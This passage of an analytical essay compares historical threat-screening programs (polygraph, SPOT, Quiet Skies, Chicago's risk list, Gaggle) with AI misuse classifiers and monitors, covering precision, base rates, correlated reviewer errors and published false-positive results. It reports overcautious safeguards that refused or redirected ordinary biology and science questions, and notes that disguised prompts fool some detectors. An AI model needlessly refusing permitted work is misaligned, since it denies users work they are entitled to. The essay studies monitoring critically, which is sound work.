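False alarms had already done harm. The National Research Council cites an official commission's finding that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left the officers involved effectively suspended, sometimes for years. The committee was just as worried about officials who believed that passing the test "cleared" someone. Under the lenient threshold, a pass lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated an account as safe because its classifier had never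 flagged it.

### Adding a second review

The committee thought that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to a fuller investigation. Doctors often screen this way. Many of the women flagged by a mammogram do not have cancer, and a biopsy then shows which ones do. This works because the biopsy is more accurate than the mammogram. The committee knew of no comparable follow-up test for spies.

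AI companies also follow up on flags, with a slower model, a human reviewer or both. Suppose a reviewer at the invented company checks all 100,899 flags and upholds 90 percent of the true ones. The share of upheld flags that are true then depends on how many false flags the reviewer also upholds.

| | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
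| With a reviewer who upholds 1% of false flags | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| With a reviewer who upholds 20% of false flags | 810 | 20,000 | 4% |

The better reviewer raises precision about fiftyfold but dismisses 90 real threats. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated hacking tools, gives the general rule that if two stages make their errors independently, their sensitivities multiply and so do their false positive rates. Here, the combined sensitivity is 81 percent and the combined false positive rate is 1 in 100,000.

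Independence means that a harmless case that misled the classifier is no more likely than any other harmless case to mislead the reviewer. This is a strong assumption. If a classifier flags a crime novelist's draft because it reads like a real plan, a reviewer who sees only the same draft may well agree. Even occasional shared errors can make the review much less effective. A reviewer who would otherwise uphold 1 percent of false flags will uphold about 20 percent if whatever misled the classifier also misleads the reviewer in 19 percent of them.

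More reviewers would not fix this. Suppose the company adds another reviewer who also upholds 90 percent of true flags and is misled by the same 19 percent of false ones. That reviewer would dismiss some real threats but hardly any of the remaining false alarms, leaving 729 true flags and about 19,000 false ones. Precision would fall slightly, to 3.7 percent.

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes when used as "judges" that grade or compare answers. None of these experiments involved misuse flags, but the results are discouraging for a company that wants one model to check another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten judges built from small open models which of two answers was better. The judges' errors overlapped so much that the ten provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Three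 leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on the same kind of task, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap between models from the same developer, so using a reviewer from a different developer may help somewhat. But it also found more overlap between more accurate models, the ones a company would most want as reviewers.

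Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined an arrangement closer to AI misuse monitoring, in which a cheap model judges every case and passes the uncertain ones to a more expensive model. The expensive models repeated 96 percent of the errors that one cheap model was most confident about. If the models' errors were independent, they would have repeated about 50 percent. At best, the two-step arrangement was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

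A reviewer is more likely to catch the classifier's mistakes by using different evidence, such as the user's earlier conversations or a report from someone who knows them. Reaching a judgment before seeing the classifier's also helps. The National Research Council warned that polygraph examiners who see a colleague's result first will agree with it more often but probably be less accurate.

SPOT required two officers to agree on a referral, but they were watching the same passenger, so someone who was just afraid of flying could mislead both. The bag search that followed was a better check, because a gun in a bag is evidence no matter how nervous its owner looks.

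### When low precision is acceptable

A screening system that is wrong about 99 percent of the people it flags may still be acceptable if a flag does them little harm and a missed threat does a lot. Nearly everyone who sets off an airport metal detector is carrying keys or wearing a belt, yet few people think airports should remove the detectors. The National Research Council accepted this reasoning, saying that a strict threshold makes sense when false positives do little harm and that the case for one grows with the damage a missed spy could do.

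A simple expected-cost rule makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the chance that a flagged user is a real threat, C the harm done by acting against a harmless user, and B the harm that acting against a real threat would prevent. On average, acting prevents p × B and costs (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which means when:

p > C / (B + C)

The table applies the rule to three responses. The values are invented, and one unit is the harm of wrongly blocking one answer.

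| Response | Harm if the user is harmless (C) | Harm prevented if the threat is real (B) | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an answer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ban the user | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Report the user to the police | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

With these values, the classifier's 0.9 percent precision is enough to justify blocking an answer but far too low for a ban. Adding the independent reviewer raises precision to 45 percent, which justifies a ban but is slightly too low for a police report. With the reviewer who shares the classifier's mistakes, precision is 4 percent, and the company should go no further than blocking.

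A mistaken police report should be counted as a serious harm. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case of a Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. They accused him of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversations. The report may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man was detained and kept from his son.

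Someone worried about mass killings could object that 10,000 is far too low a value for the harm a police report might prevent. Raising it to 1 million lowers the precision needed to about 1 percent, which the classifier alone nearly reaches. But relying on the classifier alone would mean sending the police about 100,000 names. They could not investigate each one properly, so the average report would prevent much less harm than assumed. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but did not say how many led to arrests or charges, so outsiders cannot estimate their precision.

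A company can also easily misuse the rule by applying a single average to every flag. If half of its flags have a 90 percent chance of being right and the other half have no chance, average precision is 45 percent, but the company should treat the two halves very differently. When it considers a harsher response, it should also count only the harm prevented beyond what a milder response would prevent.

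The National Research Council declined to recommend a numerical cost-benefit analysis for polygraph screening. It thought the evidence was too weak to estimate many of the quantities, and it saw no scientific way to weigh an employee's ruined career against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. These are good reasons not to trust any particular cutoff. We can be much more confident that reporting someone to the police requires better evidence than blocking an answer, because a wrongful report is plainly worse than a wrongly blocked answer.

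Companies can also respond more harshly as evidence builds up. When ChatGPT users try to find child sexual abuse material, OpenAI now shows a warning, deletes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Repeated flags are good evidence if each has a separate basis, but poor evidence if the classifier keeps making the same mistake, as it might with a novelist who returns to the same manuscript every day.

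### Why thresholds for spam do not carry over

Companies have much more experience with common misuse, such as spam, than with planned attacks, so they may be tempted to reuse a threshold that has worked well for common misuse. The next table changes only the base rate. The invented classifier still has 90 percent sensitivity and a 0.1 percent false positive rate.

| What the classifier screens | Base rate | Precision |
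|---|---|---|
| A test set that is half harmful | 50% | 99.9% |
| Accounts on a service with a lot of spam | 5% | 98% |
| Posts, for a rarely broken rule | 0.1% | 47% |
| Users, for plans to do serious harm | 0.001% | 0.9% |

A company could reasonably let this classifier close spam accounts automatically and leave the 2 percent of closures that are mistakes to an appeals process. To match that precision for users planning serious harm, at the same sensitivity, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 5 million harmless users.

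The top row shows why test results can mislead. Misuse is rare in the real world but not in the benchmarks used to study it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore avoids the popular F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and so depends on how common harmful cases are in the benchmark. F1 can also hide large differences. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated search for employees who threaten their own company, two models scored 0.80, but one flagged three people and the other flagged 41.

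Mistakes about common misuse also tend to be milder. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes using a language model to estimate how much content breaks a platform's rules. When experts checked the model's false positives, they typically found material that came close to breaking a rule. But someone wrongly suspected of planning a massacre may have done nothing close to it.

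Common misuse also gives a company many cases to learn from. Recipients report spam, and reviewers can usually recognize it on sight. OpenAI could evaluate its new detector for child sexual abuse images against its old one because both found enough real cases to compare. It estimated that the new detector would flag 48 percent fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, which would make each flag roughly twice as likely to be right.

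In *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing* (2025), privacy and security analyst Jim Harper argued to a Senate committee that police see enough thefts and frauds to recognize the patterns behind them. Terrorist attacks, he argued, are too rare to have patterns that anyone could look for. That may go too far, since some attackers announce their plans or seek similar kinds of help. But a company will have few confirmed cases for testing whether a pattern it has noticed is real.

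The shortage of known attackers makes it hard to choose a threshold. Suppose a company knows of 20 users who went on to attack someone, and its classifier flags 18 of them. The measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 68 to 99 percent. If the company then raises the threshold to flag fewer harmless users, it can count the false flags it avoids but only guess how many attackers it will miss.

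## Did computer scoring do better than officers' judgment?

A supporter of threat screening could accept the evidence against SPOT but blame the officers, arguing that people read faces badly and apply different standards, whereas software needn't look at faces and treats identical cases identically. This view has some support. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) notes that courts and prisons already use statistical scores to predict who will reoffend, and describes these scores as more reliable than expert opinion, though only moderately accurate.

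Governments and schools have also tried computer scoring for dangers closer to the ones AI companies look for. Quiet Skies, another TSA program, selected travelers by automated rules. Chicago's police scored people for their risk of involvement in gun violence. Thousands of US school districts use software that scans what students write. None of the evaluations compared the software with officers judging the same people, so they don't show which was more accurate. They do show which of SPOT's problems remained when a computer selected people.

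### How Quiet Skies selected travelers

On December 25, 2009, a passenger tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. He was not on the government's watchlist of known or suspected terrorists. In 2010, TSA began writing screening rules to find people like him whom no agency had yet identified.

GAO reviewed these rules in 2019. Analysts in TSA's intelligence office turned current intelligence into conditions a computer could check, such as being in a certain age range and flying from a certain country. A Customs and Border Protection system then looked for matches among people due to fly to the United States. Those who matched got a pat-down and a closer search of their belongings.

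TSA called the full set of rules Silent Partner. About 7 percent of them were also Quiet Skies rules. Travelers who matched a Quiet Skies rule got the same extra screening on later flights within or out of the United States, for a limited time or number of flights. Quiet Skies became fully operational in April 2012. GAO stressed that a match did not mean TSA had judged someone to be high-risk.

In March 2018, TSA began putting air marshals on as many flights with Quiet Skies passengers as it could. The marshals recorded whether these passengers fidgeted, sweated, trembled or stared. According to The Points Guy, their checklist also included touching one's face and going to the bathroom. TSA had automated the choice of whom to watch, but the marshals still looked for much the same signs as SPOT officers.

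After each flight, the marshals either described anything suspicious or filed "nothing to report." These reports could have helped TSA learn which rules were picking out the wrong people. But officials in the intelligence office, which wrote the rules, told GAO that they did not regularly review the reports.

Lawyers and privacy and civil rights staff met with the intelligence office every quarter to check that current intelligence supported each rule, and the office dropped one unsupported rule in 2019. However, officials estimated that they had put about 90 percent of rule changes into effect on verbal approval and written the justification afterward. TSA's procedures allowed this only in urgent circumstances, which the same officials thought had arisen once in three years. A computer applies even a badly justified rule consistently, so a mistake in approving one affects everyone who matches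 it.

### What the 58 watchlisted travelers prove

TSA had tried once to find out whether the rules worked. In January 2019, it counted how many Quiet Skies passengers from the previous four and a half years had later been added to the terrorist watchlist. GAO pointed out that the count left out the 93 percent of rules that belonged only to Silent Partner. TSA also had no comparable figure for other passengers, so even its own officials found the result hard to interpret.

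DHS OIG audited Quiet Skies the following year. HSToday reports that the auditors found TSA had never set goals for the program, so it could not measure success. TSA had also broken its own privacy guidance, which prohibited using Quiet Skies data for anything beyond checkpoint screening. Air marshals used the data for surveillance before TSA changed the guidance in April 2019. Software faults in 2017 and 2018 kept people on the list after they should have come off it. Others on the list missed their extra screening because airlines had not marked their boarding passes.

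TSA rejected the criticism that it had not shown the program made flying safer. Its head, David Pekoske, wrote that 58 people selected between 2014 and 2020 were later added to the watchlist, and that those selected were therefore "approximately 30 times more likely to pose an actual high risk" than random passengers (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds*).

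Even if that ratio is correct, nearly all selectees may have been harmless, because so few passengers ever end up on the watchlist. The next table uses three invented rates for random passengers and shows how many selectees it would take to produce 58 cases at each rate.

| Random passengers later watchlisted | Selectees later watchlisted | Total selectees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 333 | 19,000 |
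| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 193,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 33,333 | 1.9 million |

All three rows fit Pekoske's figures. In the middle row, TSA gives extra screening to about 3,300 people for each one who is later added to the watchlist.

Later watchlisting may also not be independent of TSA's rules, because the people who maintain the watchlist may have relied on the same information as TSA. Suppose an intelligence report links a travel route to a terrorist group. TSA writes a rule about the route, and another agency nominates some of the same travelers for the watchlist. The rule then looks accurate even if the report was wrong. The published version of the audit conceals the rules, but Harper thinks its wording suggests they have some connection to other federal watchlists.

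Being selected could lead to watchlisting. Selectees were searched more closely and, from 2018, might have had an air marshal on their flight taking notes. Anything odd that the searchers or the marshal noticed could have prompted another agency to look into the passenger. An equally odd passenger whom the rules had missed would not have received this scrutiny.

The comparison with a random passenger may be unfair too. Everyone on the Quiet Skies list had recently flown in from abroad. If the random passengers included people who had flown only within the US, part of the thirtyfold difference may reflect foreign travel. TSA would have learned more by comparing selectees with other international travelers and counting only watchlistings based on evidence from outside the program.

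A place on the watchlist reflects suspicion rather than proof. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Flash Report*, air marshals followed a colleague's wife on domestic flights for two years while she was on the watchlist. The FBI later closed her case as a mistaken identity.

TSA began using a new measure of effectiveness for Quiet Skies in fall 2020 and for Silent Partner in May 2023. GAO accepted this as fulfilling its recommendation, but GAO's update doesn't describe the method or the results.

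### The end of Quiet Skies

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* reports that the department justified the decision by saying the program cost $200 million a year, had not stopped a single terrorist attack, and had been used to target political opponents and benefit allies. TSA's intelligence office had spent only about $1.2 million on the rules in roughly the first six years, so most of the later cost was presumably for air marshals.

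The failure to stop an attack is weaker evidence against the program than it sounds. Attackers are so rare that even a good program might not encounter one in 13 years, and nobody can count the attackers it deterred. Because attackers are so rare, the absence of attacks could not show that the program worked either.

Noem did not publish the evidence of political use and called on Congress to investigate. The House Oversight Committee (2025) said DHS's findings confirmed its concerns, and it requested more documents. In September, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, Rand Paul, reported that air marshals had watched Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman who later became director of national intelligence, on at least five flights in 2024. The surveillance began a day after she publicly criticized Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Paul also said three Republican lawmakers had matched TSA's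 rules right after political activity.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the accusation a lie. He said in the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025) that the system had selected Gabbard automatically and had worked the same way under both parties. The New York Times had reported a nonpolitical explanation for her selection, which was that she had traveled to Lebanon and Syria and to a Vatican meeting whose host was on an FBI watchlist.

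The timing of Gabbard's surveillance is suggestive but proves little, because politicians often travel and criticize each other. Some of the committee's other examples, including the air marshal's wife, involved watchlists separate from the Quiet Skies rules. TSA's records could settle much of the dispute if they show which rule each person matched, when someone wrote it, and how many other people matched it.

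Automatic selection doesn't rule out political use either, because people write the rules and can make exceptions. A DHS official told CBS News that the husband of Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator, was put on the list in 2023 and taken off after she spoke to the head of TSA. Her spokesperson said she had not known that the program was monitoring him. Whatever the intentions were, an ordinary traveler could not have spoken to the head of TSA.

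### Chicago's list of people at risk

The first version of the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List used arrest records to try to predict who would become a homicide victim. For each person, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology counted how many people arrested with that person had later died in a homicide. They also counted victims who had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. More links to victims meant a higher score, and recent links counted for more.

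In March 2013, the department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people. Saunders and colleagues at the research organization RAND studied whether the list reduced gun violence. The police would not assign people to it at random, but some people with high scores were left off, partly because headquarters used its own judgment and partly because each district had its own ranking. The researchers drew a comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, giving more weight to those who most resembled people on the list in age, arrest history, score and other characteristics.

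Over the next year, people on the list were about as likely as the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting. The city had about four fewer homicides a month after the list came out. But the researchers found a similar drop when they reran the analysis with a false start date in any of the six preceding months, so the decline had begun before the list came out.

However, people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, a figure based on only nine people. The police's explanation was that officers checked the list for suspects after a shooting. The researchers suggest this may have helped solve some crimes. It also makes arrests a poor test of whether the list identified dangerous people, because a shooter on the list was more likely to be caught than one who wasn't.

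The study was not designed to test the accuracy of the scores, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Three of the 426 people on the list, or 0.7 percent, died in a homicide within a year. The next table compares that rate with those of other groups.

| Comparison group | Homicide victims in a year | Risk of people on the list, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People with an arrest record and a link to a homicide victim | 0.36% | 2 times as high |
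| People with an arrest record but no such link | 0.03% | 24 times as high |
| Residents with no criminal record | 0.003% | 233 times as high |

The same list can therefore look 233 times better than chance or only twice as good, depending on the comparison. These ratios are all imprecise because they rest on only three deaths. The police could have achieved most of the 233-fold difference by looking for people with any link to a homicide victim, without ranking them. TSA's figure of 30 also leaves open what a simpler method would have achieved.

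The list also missed 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year, partly because it was short and partly because 85 of the victims had no criminal record the model could use to score them.

Later versions may have been much better. According to the developers, 29 percent of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This is the most encouraging figure for computer scoring in any of the three programs. Part of the improvement comes from choosing an outcome that is easier to predict, since "involved" covers more than being killed and 18 months is longer than a year. If the developers counted arrests, the 29 percent may also include people whom the police caught because they were on the list.

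Independent evaluations might have settled this question, but they lagged behind the software. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 through 5. When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5. AI companies also replace their classifiers, so they may learn little about a new one from a careful study of an old one.

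By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, because the later versions covered everyone arrested in the previous four years. That could include someone arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim with no arrests. The model counted arrests even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so they could not reflect anything people did or stopped doing during that time.

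Officers also had little idea how to use the predictions. RAND's researchers interviewed commanders and watched 48 presentations at police management meetings during the pilot. In more than two-thirds of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. Most commanders told officers only to make contact with the people on it. The scores did not distinguish likely attackers from likely victims, who presumably need very different kinds of attention.

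Police officials remained confused about the program as it grew. One district commander told the inspector general's staff that about 95 percent of people with scores were gang members or associates, but only 16 percent were confirmed members in the department's data. Senior police staff said no outside agency had access to the scores, but prosecutors and the county sheriff received some of them, and all sworn officers could look them up. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the police also used the scores to pick people for targeted busts. The department ended the program in November 2019.

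### Software that reads students' writing

School monitoring is the closest of these cases to AI misuse monitoring, because the software scans what people write. *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes one product, Gaggle, which about 1,500 districts use to monitor roughly 6 million students. A machine-learning algorithm looks for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence in students' searches, documents and messages on school devices and accounts. It sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to the company's human reviewers. If they think the problem may be serious, they alert the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent.

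The companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the public learns them only when schools keep their own records, as the district in Lawrence, Kansas, did. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, analyzed data that the Associated Press obtained through a records request. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. Students in a photography class had to go to the principal's office because the software wrongly detected nudity. Another student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health."

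A precision of about one-third is far better than the 0.9 percent in the earlier example of users planning serious harm. But the school figure covers a much wider range of problems, including some that are common among teenagers, such as distress and bullying. It also counts only alerts that remained after Gaggle's own review. And "not a nonissue" is a loose standard, which an alert could meet because a student was having a bad week.

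In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's alerts involved nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10 percent of enrollment. At the district's arts school, they involved about one in four students. Creative writing may be part of the reason. One student there was called in over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A company monitoring an AI system that people use to write fiction should expect similar mistakes.

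These figures cover only the students the software flagged. Nobody in Lawrence or Vancouver reported checking a sample of unflagged writing for missed threats. A Vancouver counselor said Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm risks, but students found ways around it once they knew it was flagging them. If so, the software may gradually miss more of the students who most want to hide something.

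Schools have also had successes. The same counselor said families often had not known their child was struggling. In another Washington district, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately used the monitored system to ask staff for help. Lawrence officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Nobody knows how many of these students would have gotten help without the monitoring.

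Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence. They quote a 2023 RAND study that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the study, said that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counselors. Vancouver's latest three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as employing one extra counselor, so a useful study would compare the two.

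Counting what schools do after an alert cannot replace such research. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state mental health law. A hospitalization shows that adults took an alert seriously, but they may have been wrong to. Some of the hospitalizations may have saved a life, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

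Lawrence has since switched from Gaggle to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. Gaggle's false alarm figures may not apply to ManagedMethods. Student journalists had requested records about both products. In July 2026, a judge ordered the district to pay attorney fees to students who had sued it, because the district had violated the state's open records law, according to the Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*.

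### What automation fixed

Software largely removed the inconsistency that GAO had found among SPOT officers, because two travelers with the same details match the same rule at any airport. But a bad rule causes mistakes everywhere the software is used, not just at one officer's checkpoint. For example, if the software treats "mental health" as a warning sign, it will wrongly flag every student who writes an essay on the subject.

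Automation also produced better records. SPOT officers kept no record of most people they let pass. In Chicago, everyone with an arrest record had a score, including people who stayed off the list, and RAND needed those scores to build its comparison group. TSA staff tracked the size of the Quiet Skies list, which helped them find and correct a software update's error that had wrongly kept 808 people on it. An AI company can also run a new classifier on stored conversations to see whom it would have flagged.

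None of these records show who was dangerous, and the outcomes the programs counted were poor substitutes. TSA judged its results against a watchlist that may have drawn on the same intelligence as its rules. Chicago's police had the list when they made arrests, so it could have influenced whom they arrested. Schools mostly recorded their own reactions.

Using software also left open the question of how to respond to a flag. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting online with friends who had teased her by calling her Mexican. When one asked about her plans, she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

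The algorithm had found a message that did contain violent words. The larger mistake was how adults responded under a new state law that required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment." By then Gaggle had no say in what happened. An AI company can decide whether to block an answer or close an account, but it gives up much of that control when it gives a user's name to the police.

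## How often are AI misuse classifiers wrong?

Published figures for how often misuse classifiers flag harmless material range from zero to more than 80 percent. Some of that spread comes from real differences between classifiers, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers tested, counted as one case and meant by "harmless." Outside researchers cannot test the classifiers that companies such as Anthropic run on their own users, so the most detailed evidence concerns other systems.

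### Two independent comparisons

Researchers at CeSIA, an AI safety center in Paris, have twice compared systems that are open to outside testing. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested 11 of them. Five were specialized filters, and six were general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which the researchers asked whether a prompt was harmful. The test set had 990 plainly worded prompts, sorted into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions.

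GPT-4 had the best overall score, catching about 87 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 1.5 percent of harmless ones. NeMo, a filter from the chipmaker NVIDIA, wrongly flagged 18.9 percent of harmless prompts. LLM Guard flagged no harmless prompts but missed nearly every plainly worded harmful one. A false positive rate means little without the sensitivity, the share of harmful prompts caught, because a classifier that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero.

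Sensitivity also varied with the subject. GPT-4 caught every plainly worded prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons but only 30 percent of those in a category called "expert advice," where harmful prompts are presumably harder to tell from harmless ones. A classifier's average sensitivity therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind are in the test.

The second, larger comparison, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Its main test used 1,100 harmful requests, spread evenly over 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones, and excluded borderline cases. The leading system caught 94.9 percent of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. Several others did almost as well.

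However, 300 harmless requests are too few to establish a very low error rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 300. On a service that handles 10 million harmless requests a day, it would wrongly flag 100,000 of them.

The classifiers did far worse when harmless requests looked odd. When the researchers rewrote some harmless requests in the unusual forms that people sometimes use for forbidden ones, half of the specialized detectors wrongly flagged more than 50 percent of them. The median for general-purpose models was 14 percent. One detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95 percent of disguised harmful requests but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues concluded that the specialized systems reacted more to the form of a request than to its content. SPOT officers had a similar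 problem with travelers who looked nervous for innocent reasons.

Newer general-purpose models made fewer of these mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4 percent of the oddly written harmless requests, compared with 25.6 percent for Sonnet 4.5. The two models caught about the same number of harmful requests.

The researchers also found a flaw in their test. In the first run, a small model from Mistral caught about 97 percent of harmful requests, well ahead of the other systems, but another Mistral model had written some of those requests. When the researchers had a different model paraphrase them, the small model's score fell to 94 percent, while the other systems' scores barely changed. The small model had apparently been detecting the other Mistral model's writing style as well as the harm. A company that tests its classifier on examples written by its own models could make the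 same mistake without noticing.

### One monitor with many error rates

Neither comparison covered long conversations or AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The AI company Reflection AI tested a monitor on such work in November 2026. Its paper, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describes a small classifier that reads the activations of the company's model, Beam, and updates a harm score after each token, or word fragment, that the model processes.

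The researchers tested it on 6,282 records of agents at work, 45 percent of which contained something harmful. A separate language model had split each record into chunks of one request, action or explanation, and judged whether each chunk was harmful under a written cybersecurity policy.

The researchers chose a threshold at which the monitor flagged at most 5 percent of the harmless records in a separate validation set. At that setting, it caught 93 percent of harmful chunks in the test. With a limit of 1 percent, it caught 65 percent. The next table shows how often the monitor was wrong at the 5 percent setting, depending on what the researchers counted.

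| Harmless material | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Chunks in records with nothing harmful in them | 0.8% |
| Chunks in records that also contain something harmful | 21% |
| Whole records, all sources | 5.4% |
| Whole records, synthetic | 2.5% |
| Whole records, from deployment | 6.9% |
| Whole records, from the security company Gray Swan | 19% |
| Real users' coding sessions, from another dataset | 0.6% |
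| Single questions about cybersecurity, from another dataset | 5.7% |

All eight figures describe the same classifier with the same settings. A company whose customers mostly write ordinary software might see a rate near the 0.6 percent, while one serving security professionals should expect many more false alarms. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, but the gap between synthetic and deployment records is clearer. The monitor wrongly flagged harmless deployment records nearly three times as often as harmless synthetic ones.

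The 21 percent figure may be too high. When the researchers read flagged chunks that the judge had labeled harmless, many seemed harmful. The judge had apparently mislabeled them, so some of the flags counted as the monitor's errors were correct.

Other choices could make the monitor look better than it is. The researchers left a chunk out of the test when the judge could not settle on an answer. Those chunks are probably among the hardest to classify, and a monitor in real use would still have to score them.

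### Messages, conversations and accounts

A false positive rate always has a unit, and companies often leave it unclear. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* harmless messages is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05 percent of messages, or one in 2,000, and a regular user has 50 conversations a year of 20 messages each.

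| Unit | Harmless messages | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 | 0.05% |
| Conversation | 20 | 1% |
| Account, over a year | 1,000 | 39% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these three figures. Which one matters most to a user depends on how the company responds to a flag. If each flag only blocks one answer, the rate per message is a fair guide to the nuisance. If a single flag could lead to a ban, the rate per account matters much more. A company that acted only after an account's third flag would wrongly act on about 1.4 percent of accounts.

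False alarms tend to cluster on the same people, because some people's ordinary work keeps resembling misuse. Reflection AI's results are consistent with this. Its published figures imply that a harmless record had about 13 chunks on average. If the monitor had flagged 0.8 percent of chunks at random, it would have flagged about 10 percent of the harmless records, but it flagged only 5.4 percent. Differences in record length could explain part of that gap, but false alarms probably also clustered in some records.

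When false flags bunch together, a few users get most of them. In the invented example, fewer than 39 percent of harmless accounts would ever get a flag, but more than 1.4 percent might get three. A rule that waits for several flags therefore protects someone who writes security software all day less than the calculation suggests.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic trains what it calls Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version refused 0.38 percent of production traffic and a newer one 0.05 percent. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a two-stage design, in which a low-compute check of the model's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

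A classifier's refusal rate includes correct refusals, but it still sets a rough upper limit on the false positive rate because nearly all traffic is harmless. A classifier that refuses 0.05 percent of all traffic cannot be wrongly refusing much more than 0.05 percent of harmless traffic.

Other Anthropic safeguards intervene far more often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They redirected almost all biology queries to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that cut these fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. The company said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be misused. If so, about 85 percent of the original fallbacks were unnecessary by the company's later standard.

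Releasing Fable 5 in that form may still have been reasonable. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months, and users whose questions went to the older model still got answers. But a reader who knew only that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions would not have guessed how often they triggered unnecessarily in biology.

Safeguards interfered much more than average with users whose work fell into a restricted field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 answered 93 percent of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a standard exam in graduate-level science. Its score fell to 56 percent when the testers counted safeguard refusals as failures, so the safeguards must have been triggered by more than a third of the questions. A science student could therefore have seen many more refusals than someone drafting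 emails.

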